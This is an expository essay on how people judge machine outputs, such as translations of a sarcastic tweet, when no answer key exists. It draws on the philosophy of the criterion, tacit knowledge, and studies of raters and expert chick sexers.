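# Judging machine outputs when the target is hard to put into words

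## What it means to judge without an answer key

People who use machine translation, writing assistants or research tools have to decide whether the output is good. For some tasks they can check it against a fixed answer, as a teacher marks arithmetic with an answer key. Many other tasks have no key, and often nobody could have written one. For example, nobody has a list of all the good translations of a sentence, or a complete account of what makes a legal memo good. Teachers, editors and translators have long worked without a key. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because developers rely on such judgements to compare and train their systems.

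A small case shows the difficulty. Simon, Castilho and colleagues (2022), in *TransCasm*, took sarcastic English tweets from an older collection and translated them into French. One of the tweets reads "a nice long wait in the doctors office should calm my nerves". Suppose two machine translation systems receive this sentence. One returns *Une belle longue attente dans le bureau du médecin devrait calmer mes nerfs*, which follows the English nearly word for word. The other returns *Rien de tel qu'une bonne longue attente chez le médecin pour me calmer les nerfs*, roughly "Nothing like a good long wait at the doctor's to calm my nerves". (Neither comes from a real system; the pair is an invention.)

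A bilingual reader sees at once that the *rien de tel* version is better. It sounds like a person grumbling, while the word-for-word version is stiff, and a French reader could almost take it for a sincere, slightly odd remark about waiting rooms. Yet the same bilingual reader, given only the English, might never have come up with *rien de tel que*. If asked beforehand what makes a good French version, she probably wouldn't have mentioned using a stock phrase that French speakers use for sincere recommendations and can therefore use for mock ones. She notices that quality only after reading the sentence.

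### Terms

The **target** is what the output should achieve, whether or not anyone can state it. For irony, we can state it in part. In *Translating irony*, a comparison of two Polish versions of *Pride and Prejudice*, Żochowska (2021) says that readers of a translation must be able to reach both the literal and the implied meaning, and that the translator should not explain the joke. The English collection pairs the tweet with a plain paraphrase, "waiting at the doctor office will stress me out". A French translation of that paraphrase would give the writer's opinion correctly but miss the target because it would lose the irony. Still, someone who cannot already recognize irony in French could not use Żochowska's condition to rank the two French versions.

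A **reference answer** is an answer chosen in advance to compare outputs against. For the tweet, it could be a professional's French version, but another good version may look nothing like it. In Austen's novel, Elizabeth Bennet quotes the saying "Keep your breath to cool your porridge". One of Żochowska's two translators kept the porridge, and the other replaced the saying with a mock beatitude blessing those who have nothing to say and refrain from putting it into words. If either translation were the reference, the other would look like a mistake. *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025), a set of experiments on how language models translate proverbs, found current automatic metrics unreliable for figurative language.

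The distinction between a **criterion** and a **standard** comes from Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, an article on how university teachers mark student work. A criterion is a property of the work, such as keeping the irony or sounding like natural French, while a standard is a level of quality. "A French reader who meets the sentence cold will not take it for sincere" sets a standard for keeping the irony, because it fixes how much has to survive. People can have either without the other. The bilingual reader can say that one version keeps more of the irony without having decided how much is enough. An editor may know which translations are fit to print without being able to list the properties that make them so. Everyday complaints that a judge "has no standard" confuse the two, which matters to the argument, taken up in the next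 section, that judging without a stated standard is circular.

A **rubric** is a written list of criteria for scoring an output, usually with points or weights. A rubric for the tweet might give forty points for meaning, forty for tone and twenty for fluency. A **holistic judgement** is a verdict on the whole output, made before or without scoring separate criteria. Sadler describes a holistic marker as noticing particular features while forming an impression of the whole, converting that impression directly into a grade, and then reflecting on the reasons for it.

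A score built from separate criteria can differ from a rating of the whole. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had 75 native speakers of 15 languages rate marketing emails that seven language models had translated from English. The raters scored each email from 0 to 3 on fidelity to the content, fidelity to the style, suitability for the audience, and overall quality. Across all the models, the three criteria averaged 1.79, 1.90 and 2.02, while overall quality averaged 1.68. Overall quality also had the lowest average of the four for every model. No set of weights could produce that result, because a weighted average cannot fall below its lowest component. Perhaps the raters saw faults that none of the three criteria covered, or perhaps they were just harsher about the whole than about the parts, but the averages don't show which.

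**Reliability** is how far repeated judgements, or different judges, give the same result. **Validity** is how far a judgement tracks the quality it is meant to track. A study of literary translation shows both at work. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave 15 keen readers the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, each in a published human translation and in a version by AI agents, with two readers to a book. After reading both versions of the whole excerpt, the two readers preferred the same one for only 6 of the 15 books, where coin tosses would have given seven or eight. With passages of about 300 words side by side, they agreed 64% of the time, and about 80% of the time when both thought one version much better. So reliability depended heavily on how much text the readers judged at once and on how plain the difference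 was. The two French versions of the tweet sit at the easy end on both counts. (Irony as such does not: Van Doren and colleagues found that raters agreed less about idioms and puns than about holiday references.)

Agreement does not guarantee validity. If five readers all missed the sarcasm in the tweet and preferred the word-for-word version because it was closer to the English wording, their judgments would be perfectly reliable but wrong. The novel readers are a less clear example. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they thought the version they preferred was the human one, although they correctly identified the machine's version only 17 times in 30, which is close to chance. They may have inferred a human author from prose they liked, or they may have liked the prose better because they believed a person had written it. In the second case, their preferences partly reflected a poorly founded belief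 about authorship. The study's design does not separate these explanations.

Validity also assumes that there is a right judgement to reach. Sadler assumes that each piece of student work has a "true" appraisal, which marking approximates, and admits that this begs a question. The assumption seems harmless for the tweet, but it is less so for two decent translations of a whole novel. Ferstler and colleagues regard some of their readers' disagreement as an integral part of literary judgement.

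### Four reasons a target is hard to state

The simplest reason a task may lack an answer key is that it has many good answers. If thirty students answer the same essay question, several may write excellent essays that share neither a thesis nor a structure. Sadler calls such tasks "divergent" and notes that teachers in many fields want this variety. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen points out that an open-ended request to an AI system has so many correct responses that nobody could list them all for comparison.

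A judge without an answer key may still have a complete set of criteria. Sadler describes a class of works, more common in technological fields, where students devise their own strategy for solving some type of problem. The teacher asks whether the strategy works, what it costs to run and how well it handles difficult cases. Students are free to choose the design, but those three criteria fully define its quality.

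Prose style is harder, because the judge can recognise good style but cannot say what makes it good. The novel readers' comments included "having soul" for a human translation and "translation for dummies" for a machine one. These verdicts are clear, but they would teach a translator little about how to write better. Knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully state is usually called **tacit knowledge**. Sadler, drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, thinks that some of the characteristics markers respond to may be impossible to put into words even in principle. Such knowledge can be quite ordinary. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which people do easily although they would struggle to specify precisely what makes the answer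 correct.

A client commissioning a logo often has no settled preference until she sees the options. She asks for something modern but warm, looks at six drafts, and realizes that she dislikes the ones with leaves. In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman describe the same thing in people who ask a language model for summaries or ideas. These users may not yet fully understand their goal, and their understanding can change as they work.

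This differs from tacit knowledge, although in both cases the person can't say beforehand what she wants. An editor with settled taste in prose should choose the same paragraph if she sees the options again next week, in any order. The client's choice may depend on which drafts she happened to see first, and if she changes her mind, it can be hard to tell whether she has made an error or learned something. Her case also differs from one in which people simply want different things. Doshi-Velez and Glassman mention one clinician who reads a patient's summary for chronic conditions and another who reads it for possible bad reactions to a new treatment. Both may know exactly what they need, but a summary can meet one clinician's need without meeting the other's.

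Some outputs are too advanced for a judge to recognise as good, even with the answer in front of her. Huyen remarks that most people can tell when a first-grader's mathematics is wrong, but few can do so for work at PhD level. The target of a proof is easy to state (every step must follow from what came before), but a layperson cannot tell whether an advanced proof meets it. The obstacle is the judge's ability, and it can arise whether or not the target is well stated.

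The tweet becomes a case of this kind if the person comparing the two French versions is an English speaker with a little school French. She understands the sarcasm perfectly and can say what she wants from a translation, but she may well pick the word-for-word version because *longue*, *calmer* and *nerfs* match the English so closely. Her mistake is systematic, so ten more people like her would probably all choose the wrong sentence too.

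Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with systematic errors of this sort. Following earlier work, they place tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" (clear criteria, and experts who reliably agree) to "fuzzy" (no clear criteria, and room for reasonable experts to differ). They call fuzzy tasks "hard to supervise" when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves needed. On their account, physicists widely accepted the aether without supporting evidence until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. A layperson faced with the unread proof can in principle find a mathematician, since proving a theorem counts as a crisp task. That remedy wasn't available for the aether, because the physicists who were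 wrong about it were also the best available judges.

A judge who knows the field and pays attention can in principle assess the essay, the prose style and the logo, but she would need help to assess the proof. Much confusion comes from treating these cases alike, which is easy to do because the word "fuzzy" covers both spotting a bus and working out what a research paper implies. A bilingual reader can tell a good translation from a bad one in a few seconds, so it is a mistake to conclude that nobody can do this just because nobody can define a good translation. A more dangerous mistake is for someone who knows good prose when she sees it to conclude that she would also know a sound research plan, because success at easier judgements doesn't justify that confidence.

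Real tasks often lack an answer key for several of these reasons at once. A research plan may be one of many good options, appeal to a reviewer's taste in problems, change the reviewer's idea of what the project is for, and contain a flaw that the reviewer lacks the training to see. Only the last prevents the reviewer from judging the plan competently, and it is the one the reviewer is least likely to notice.

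### When there is something to check against

Computer code is the standard contrast. Huyen points out that anyone can run a model's function for the greatest common divisor on 15 and 20, and if it does not return 5, it is wrong. Collections of test problems for code-writing models, such as OpenAI's HumanEval, check answers the same way. One HumanEval problem calls for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A solution counts as correct if it passes all seven of the problem's test cases. For example, given the list 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0, the function must return true at a threshold of 0.95, because 5.0 and 5.9 are only 0.9 apart, and false at 0.8.

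The check does not require a single right answer. Programmers could write this function in dozens of ways, and the tests check only what the program does when it runs. In that sense code is as open-ended as an essay. Passing the tests is also not the same as meeting the target. A program that only stored the seven expected results would pass but be useless on an eighth list, and a correct program may still be too tangled for any colleague to maintain. Judging whether code is readable is much more like judging the tweet.

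Some parts of an activity can also be easier to check than others. Huyen notes that anyone can see the result of a chess game, but the strength of a single mid-game move is much harder to assess.

Unlike the other examples, the code can be run, which gives a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. Sadler thinks there is no objective and independent way to validate teachers' judgements of student work; averaging several markers only adds more judgements of the same type. For the French tweet, the nearest equivalent of running the code is to show the sentence to French readers and see whether they hear the grumble, which again relies on people's judgement.

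## The argument that judging requires a stated standard

A bilingual reader who prefers *Rien de tel qu'une bonne longue attente* to the word-for-word French translation has no test to run and no answer key to check. A sceptical colleague might say that she is therefore only reporting which translation she likes, not judging them. Two arguments support this view, and although people often treat them as one, they need different answers.

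The **standards argument** is about whether she can judge:

1. To call an output good is to apply a standard.
2. A person has a standard only if she can state it.
3. Nobody can state the standard for a good French version of the tweet.
4. So nobody has such a standard, and nobody can judge the French versions.

The **credentials argument** is about whether anyone should believe her:

1. A verdict is evidence about an output only if we know that the judge is usually right.
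2. We can learn whether a judge is usually right only by comparing her verdicts with correct ones.
3. Where there is no answer key, correct verdicts can come only from judges like her.
4. So we cannot know that she is usually right, and her verdicts are not evidence.

A judge can answer one argument and still be open to the other. If the reader wrote a complete rubric and followed it exactly, she could state her standard, but the rubric might reward the wrong things. A wine buyer whose choices always sell but who cannot explain them has good credentials and no stated standard.

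The word "standard" is ambiguous in the first argument. If it means only a level of quality, premise 1 is false for comparisons, which don't require one. The argument is stronger if "standard" means anything that guides the reader's verdict, including criteria.

Philosophers call a source of belief "reliable" when it is usually right, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. This corresponds to validity as defined earlier, not to reliability.

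### Meno's question and the sceptics' wheel

The standards argument has a precursor in Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924). Socrates asks Meno what virtue is. Meno answers with parts of virtue, such as justice, and Socrates rejects these answers, arguing that nobody can know a part of virtue without knowing virtue itself. Meno gives up, complaining that he has made countless speeches about virtue, and thought them very good, yet now cannot say at all what it is. He then asks how Socrates can look for something when he knows nothing about what it is, and how, even if he happened to find it, he would know it was the thing he had been looking for.

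Socrates restates this as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about. Socrates leaves out Meno's last question, which matters most for judging. The bilingual reader did not have *rien de tel que* in mind beforehand, so how could she tell, when she read it, that it was what the sentence needed?

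Socrates answers that the soul is immortal and learned everything before birth, so learning is really remembering. Few people now would accept this doctrine, but part of the answer holds without it. Someone may have knowledge that she cannot yet put into words, and may use it to recognise an answer. A note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* explains the Greek phrase *to parapan* as a very strong way of saying "absolutely nothing at all", and connects it with the question whether knowing is all or nothing. Meno's puzzle is hard only if knowing is all or nothing. The reader knows what the tweet means and how French people complain, so she can recognise a good version she could not have produced. A layperson with a pile of advanced proofs is much closer to Meno's case, because she could be holding the right one without ever knowing it.

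The credentials argument descends from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek doctor and sceptic of about the second century AD. The first book of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* appears in English in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*. In one of his examples, honey tastes sweet to most people and bitter to those with jaundice. Anyone who judges which taste is the true one is either healthy or ill, so she is a party to the dispute. If she prefers one impression without a criterion and a proof, nobody has reason to trust her. ("Criterion" here means any way of telling true from false, which is broader than a property that counts for or against an output.) If she does use a criterion, she must prove that it is true. But she needs a criterion to know that the proof is sound, and that criterion needs a proof in turn, so each depends on the other.

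Sextus also anticipates two obvious replies. Philosophers who say they are better judges than other people beg the question, he argues, because they appoint themselves to decide a dispute in which they are taking part. He also rejects following the majority, because nobody can ask everyone what they think. In a passage from the second book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, he compares the mind to someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him, and so cannot tell whether it is a good likeness. An organisation whose only access to the quality of translations is a stack of verdicts is in much the same position.

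### Chisholm's three responses

Modern discussion of the circle owes most to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, a lecture he first published in 1973, Chisholm (1982) borrows an image from Descartes. Someone with a pile of apples can throw out the bad ones before they spoil the rest because she already knows how good and bad apples look, feel and taste. Someone who wants to sort her beliefs has no agreed method to start from. She needs a good method to find the good beliefs, but she can only tell that a method is good by seeing that it picks out good beliefs.

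Chisholm divides the problem into two questions. Question A is what we know, and question B is how we are to decide whether we know. He then distinguishes three positions:

- **Scepticism** holds that we cannot answer A before B or B before A, and so cannot answer either.
- **Methodism** (no relation to the church) starts with an answer to B, a general criterion, and uses it to work out what we know.
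- **Particularism** starts with an answer to A, a stock of particular things we know, and works out criteria from those.

Chisholm's methodists are empiricists such as John Locke, who held that a credible belief must be suitably related to sense experience. Chisholm objects that Locke started with a sweeping generalisation and never explained how he had arrived at it. He also thinks that empiricism rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. When David Hume applied the criterion, he was left with knowledge of his own sensations but none of trees or houses.

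Chisholm is a particularist, like G. E. Moore, who would raise a hand, say he knew it was a hand, and reject any philosophical theory that implied otherwise. Chisholm builds criteria from clear cases like this. One, which he takes from Augustine, is to trust the senses unless something about the particular occasion, such as having taken a drug, gives a reason for suspicion.

None of this would persuade an opponent, as Chisholm admits: "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." The particularist assumes that she knows certain things, and the methodist assumes that her criterion is correct. The sceptic makes assumptions too. According to Kevin McCain's *The Problem of the Criterion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptic assumes that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that if we cannot answer them independently, we cannot answer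 them at all.

McCain thinks particularism has a deeper problem than failing to persuade. If the particularist gives reasons for her starting beliefs, she is relying on something else, which raises the same question. Chisholm's main positive argument for particularism is that we do know many things. The philosopher Robert Amico thought this was not an independent reason. Chisholm replied that particularism at least makes it possible to give a reasonable account of knowledge, and that the problem has no solution.

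Still, Moore's attitude is useful against the standards argument. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"* (Hauptli, 2009) quotes his remark that "I can know things which I cannot prove". Moore also noticed that some sceptical arguments work equally well in reverse. A sceptic reasons that since Moore does not know he is awake, he does not know he is standing up. Moore reasons that since he does know he is standing up, he knows he is awake.

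The colleague likewise reasons that only stated standards count, so the reader cannot judge the tweet. The reader can reply that she plainly can judge it, so unstated standards must count too. The choice between these arguments depends on whether her verdict or the colleague's theory is more certain, and for these two French sentences her verdict surely is. If she were judging two decent translations of a whole novel, the same reply would be mere stubbornness. Hauptli similarly asks whether Chisholm's position turns into dogmatism.

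### Letting cases and principles correct each other

The second sceptical assumption is open to challenge. Neither *x* + *y* = 10 nor *x* − *y* = 2 is enough on its own to work out *x*, but together they give *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. Perhaps the questions of what we know and how we know it are like these equations, and we have to answer them together.

Philosophers call the usual procedure **reflective equilibrium**. Nelson Goodman described it in the 1950s for rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to ethics. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with general principles. Where they conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until they fit together.

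Suppose the bilingual reader starts with the principle that a translation should stay close to the original wording, but this favours the version she thinks is worse. She trusts her verdict more than the principle, so she revises the principle: a translation should keep what the writer means and how the writer means it, and closeness of wording matters less. Then she looks again at a third version that she had liked, *Ah, les joies de la salle d'attente !* ("Oh, the joys of the waiting room!"). It is idiomatic and sarcastic, but it has lost the joke about calming nerves. Because of the revised principle, she notices the omission and lowers her opinion of that version.

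McCain's article describes several replies to Chisholm that work roughly like this. Paul Moser begins with considered judgements about particular cases, as Chisholm does, but treats all of them as open to revision. Ernest Sosa lets people start with knowledge that comes from dependable faculties, even if they have no view about those faculties. They can later use that knowledge to understand why the faculties work. Coherentists, including Andrew Cling and Michael DePaul, start with beliefs about cases and about criteria, and adjust both. Earl Conee starts with only how things seem to us, and leaves open whether reflection will end in knowledge or in suspended judgement.

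These replies have problems. Moser and Sosa still start by assuming that some particular judgements are right. Cling gave up his coherentist answer for a more sceptical view, and DePaul came to agree with Chisholm that every response begs the question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conee's version may avoid begging the question, but it allows someone to use reflective equilibrium to conclude that reflective equilibrium is a good method. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of circularity is harmless.

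A more immediate limit for judging outputs is that the English speaker with a little school French can reach equilibrium too. She likes the word-for-word version, adopts the principle that a translator should keep the author's words wherever the other language has equivalents, and finds that all her verdicts now agree with it. The procedure can remove contradictions from her views, and it can improve her judgment if enough of her starting verdicts are sound, but she can't use it to find out whether they are.

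### Rubrics and cases

Graders can also be methodists or particularists. A teacher who fixes the points for meaning, tone and fluency before reading the translations is a methodist, answering question B first. An editor who keeps a folder of translations she admires and asks which of them a new one most resembles is a particularist, starting with question A. An examiner who drafts a rubric, tries it on ten scripts and then changes the weights is looking for reflective equilibrium.

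Chisholm's objections apply fairly well to rubrics. Someone can ask the teacher why tone gets forty points rather than thirty. A rubric can also mark down good work. For example, one that takes off marks for every word without a counterpart in the English would penalise *rien de tel*, the best part of the better version. Most teachers would then conclude that the rubric was at fault, which is how a particularist reasons.

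But a rubric need not be arbitrary in the way Chisholm thought Locke's criterion was. Locke wanted a test for all knowledge, so he could not appeal to anything outside the test to justify it. The teacher can appeal to facts outside her rubric. She may give tone forty points because last year's students translated every joke as a plain statement, or because the client sells greeting cards.

People can also make a rubric correct, to some extent, by adopting it. An examination board may decide that spelling counts in a translation paper, and then it does. Nobody can make a belief true by deciding that beliefs of its type are true. So some disputes about rubrics are about what to want, and evidence about quality will not settle them.

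The analogy is weakest for the particularist, because graders rarely have cases as secure as Moore's hand. An editor who builds her folder from translations like those that divided Ferstler and colleagues' novel readers is starting from examples that other competent people would reject. The tweet is a better starting point, but a folder of cases that easy may not help her much with hard ones.

Actual rubrics also contain words such as "natural" and "appropriate", and someone has to decide whether a given French sentence is natural. The rubric was supposed to replace such case-by-case decisions, so its reliance on them points to a flaw in the standards argument.

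### Rules need judgement too

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant considers whether logic could give general instructions for telling whether something falls under a rule. It could do so only by giving another rule, which would again take judgement to apply. He concludes that judgement is "a special talent that can be used but can't be taught", in Jonathan Bennett's plain English version. A school can't give this talent to a student who lacks it, however many rules it teaches.

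The same regress is a problem for premise 2, that a person has a standard only if she can state it. Suppose the standard is that a French reader should not take the sentence for sincere. To apply it, the judge must decide whether *devrait calmer mes nerfs* could pass for a sincere remark. If that decision also needs a stated standard, she might offer "a remark sounds sincere if nothing in it is exaggerated". She must then decide whether *une belle longue attente* is an exaggeration. She can keep adding definitions, but each one contains words she must apply to the sentence.

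If she always needed a further statement, nobody would ever have applied a standard. People do apply standards, so at some point she must see that the case fits without a further statement. A person can therefore apply a standard she has not stated, and premise 2 is false as a general claim about judging.

Ludwig Wittgenstein reaches a related conclusion in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one example, a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 1000, 1004, 1008, and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too. In section 201, Wittgenstein remarks that any course of action could agree with a rule on some interpretation. If following a rule always meant interpreting it, nothing would count as obeying or breaking one. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an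 interpretation, and that we show it in what we do from case to case.

Narrowing the argument does not save premise 2, because the narrower version concedes that a person can apply a standard without stating it. In that version, some unstated judgement is perhaps unavoidable, but it should be confined to steps so simple that nobody disputes them, such as checking whether a program returned "true". That is good advice where people can follow it, and it is part of why tests for computer code work so well, but nobody has reduced judging French irony to such steps.

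Another defence is to relax what counts as stating a standard, but no single reading makes premises 2 and 3 both true. If pointing to examples is enough, premise 2 looks more plausible, but premise 3 is false because the reader can point to *rien de tel* and say "like that". If stating a standard means giving a description that would let a stranger sort good versions from bad, premise 3 is probably true but premise 2 is not.

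A dispute about Sextus helps explain what having an unstated standard could mean. The scholars Jonathan Barnes and Myles Burnyeat argued that a sceptic like him could have no ordinary beliefs, since he accepted no criterion of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Barnes's argument fallacious, partly because doubting whether one has a criterion is different from lacking one. For the Epicureans, a rival school, ordinary perception was a criterion, and a sceptic who doubted this would still have that criterion unless he blinded himself.

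Kevin McCain and William Rowley make a similar point about rules: a driver who stays under 50 miles an hour acts in accordance with a speed limit even if she has never heard of it. But complying with a rule doesn't show that someone has a standard, since a car that cannot exceed 40 also complies. The test for the bilingual reader is whether her verdicts would change with the quality of the translation. If she stopped preferring the *rien de tel* version once someone removed its irony, that would be good evidence that she was responding to irony, whatever she could say about it. Psychologists have studied skills of this sort directly.

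### What remains of the credentials argument

The regress about rules shows that people can judge without a stated standard, but it gives no reason to think that any particular person judges well. Meno, for example, thought his speeches on virtue were very good, and he may have been wrong. The credentials argument therefore needs a separate answer.

The argument's first premise is too strong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* examines the principle that a source can give us knowledge only if we first know that the source is reliable. If this principle applies to every source, it applies to eyesight and memory. The philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show that sense perception is trustworthy without using it. We could try to measure its reliability by taking a sample of things people thought they saw and finding out how many were true, but we would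 have to look again to find out. By the same principle, a teacher could not trust her arithmetic key, since she has to read it, and a programmer could not trust a test result on a screen. Because the argument would disqualify all evidence, it gives no special reason to distrust people who judge translations.

Dropping the premise also creates a problem. Alston thought that a circular track record of this kind could justify trust in perception, provided that perception is reliable. He also saw that a believer in crystal balls could say the same about crystal balls. Jonathan Vogel illustrates the difficulty with the example of Roxanne, whose car has an accurate fuel gauge, although she has never found out whether it is accurate. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and, because she believes the gauge, that the tank is full. After many such observations, she concludes that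 the gauge has been right every time. An editor does the same if she grades a hundred translations, rereads her grades, agrees with all of them and concludes that she is never wrong.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick defended a condition for knowledge that helps explain why Roxanne's circular argument fails. On their condition, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, and Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion with a gauge stuck on "full". This explains her case better than the view, held by some philosophers, that such arguments fail only because they cannot persuade a doubter, since nobody doubts her gauge. The condition has problems as a general theory, because some inductive knowledge seems to violate it. The advice it suggests for checking a judge is much more modest, namely that a check is useful only if a bad judge could fail it.

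Some verdicts need no prior check. Chisholm's rule that the senses should be trusted until there is positive reason to doubt them seems right for the bilingual reader and the tweet. Once there is such a reason, though, more verdicts from the same source cannot remove it. Someone who doubts her colour vision, for example, cannot settle the doubt by looking at more colours. Machine outputs often give reasons for doubt, as when an English speaker may like a French wording only because it looks familiar.

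The third premise, that correct verdicts can come only from similar judges, is often false or at least exaggerated. Roxanne can check her fuel gauge by dipping a stick into the tank, or by seeing how much fuel it takes to fill it. A sceptic could ask why she should trust the stick, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how such demands become circular once there are no new sources to appeal to. But Roxanne is only questioning her gauge, so she can rely on her eyes and stop much earlier.

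For the tweet, someone could show each French version to people who do not know it is a translation and ask them how the writer feels about waiting. This check still relies on human understanding, but it requires only ordinary comprehension of French, not an opinion about translation quality. If these people kept taking the reader's favourite versions for sincere remarks, the reader would have failed the check.

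So the standards argument fails, and the credentials argument does not show that verdicts without an answer key are worthless. The credentials argument does support a practical demand that, where there is reason to doubt a judge, someone should find a check that she could fail and that does not consist only of her own verdicts or those of people likely to share her mistakes. Such a check is sometimes possible even when no better judge exists, as when Michelson and Morley tested for the aether by experiment.

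## Recognising quality without being able to explain it

A bilingual reader can judge the two French versions of the tweet without stating a standard. But this is an easy case, and it doesn't show how far such skills extend or whether they are impossible to put into words.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea its usual form. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". People can say they know how to ride a bicycle, but not how they keep their balance. The more famous wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

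Polanyi explains the difficulty by how people direct their attention. We can describe what we are attending to, but we are often unsure, or quite ignorant, of the cues we rely on to do so. A French reader who recognises the complaint in *Rien de tel qu'une bonne longue attente* is attending to how the writer feels. She relies on the stock phrase and the exaggeration, perhaps without noticing either. According to Polanyi, if she then concentrates on the phrase alone, she destroys its meaning.

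This is a good explanation of why a judge cannot list her cues while using them. It leaves open whether she could list them afterwards, or whether somebody watching her could. An engineer might be able to write down what cyclists do to stay upright, even if cyclists can't.

### Sibley on words like "graceful"

The philosopher Frank Sibley makes a stronger claim in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), that for some qualities no list of features would ever be enough to establish that a work has them. He separates two kinds of remark about a work of art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale colours or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that it is graceful, delicate or unbalanced takes what he calls taste, by which he means an ability to notice things rather than a personal liking.

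He agrees that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. A vase is delicate because of its colours and curves, and it is fair to ask which ones. But he denies that any description in non-aesthetic terms can guarantee that the vase is delicate.

The word "delicate" is unusual because no list of other features settles whether it applies. Someone could hear at any length that a vase is pale pink, slightly curving, lightly mottled and so on, and still sensibly wonder whether it was delicate. By contrast, anything with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" has no fixed list of criteria, but someone who shows enough abilities such as mastering facts, following complicated instructions and solving chess problems is undeniably intelligent. Even for "contract", an offer and an acceptance are enough unless something such as fraud defeats them.

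Sibley argues that no set of features can guarantee a quality such as delicacy. The features typical of delicacy, such as pale colour and slimness, are also typical of things that are insipid or anaemic. The same feature can also help one work and harm another. Regular metre gives some poems their strength but makes others monotonous, and the shade that makes one picture delicate may spoil the next. Being good at chess, by contrast, never counts against intelligence. Sibley does allow that features can rule a quality out. For example, a painting that consists only of one or two very pale bars on a pale ground cannot be gaudy.

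Like Sibley's pale colour, the French phrase *rien de tel que* has different effects in different contexts. It conveys the irony in the tweet, but it is sincere in *Rien de tel qu'une bonne soupe pour se réchauffer* ("Nothing like a good soup to warm you up"). A rubric that gave points for irony whenever the phrase appeared would wrongly give them to the sentence about soup.

Sibley thought that critics can often get a listener to see what they see by pointing to details, trying out metaphors, comparing one picture with another, repeating themselves and waving their arms. The bilingual reader can do the same by saying that *rien de tel* is how people recommend a hot bath, but this only works on someone who can hear the result. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, a far more sceptical reply to Sibley, argues that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable, so even comparative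 judgements have no rational basis. That is hard to believe of the tweet, where one version has plainly kept more of the joke.

### Hume's wine tasters

Visible evidence may later confirm a judgment that nobody can prove by argument. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, which appears in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen are asked to judge a barrel of wine that is supposed to be excellent. One calls it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approves, but notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when the barrel is emptied, there is an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

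The key is good evidence because people can see it without having a fine palate, and finding nothing in the barrel would have counted against the tasters. It also shows that each man had correctly noticed part of what was there. Before the discovery, someone comparing their two reports would probably have decided that at least one of them was imagining things.

The key confirms that the two men could detect leather and iron. It does not show that the wine was good, as both also said, and another drinker might not mind a hint of either taste. The people who laughed were not being unreasonable, because they could not tell gifted tasters from frauds until the barrel was empty.

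### What the chick sexers could not say

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the visible differences between day-old males and females are tiny. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they do it. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats a quote from Horsey in which one sexer remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

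Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers see. Biederman, a psychologist of perception, had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over a published set of pictures of chicks' genitals without finding the difference between males and females. He and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that a bump the size of a pinhead is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

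They tested the rule on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone sorted 18 pictures, nine of each sex, without being told how well they had done. Half of them then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet that showed where to find the bump and described a male's as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. When they sorted the pictures again in a different order, their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. People who repeated the test without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72%.

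The instructed novices also began to struggle with the same pictures as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the novices had probably learned much of what the professionals were using, rather than a different method that also worked.

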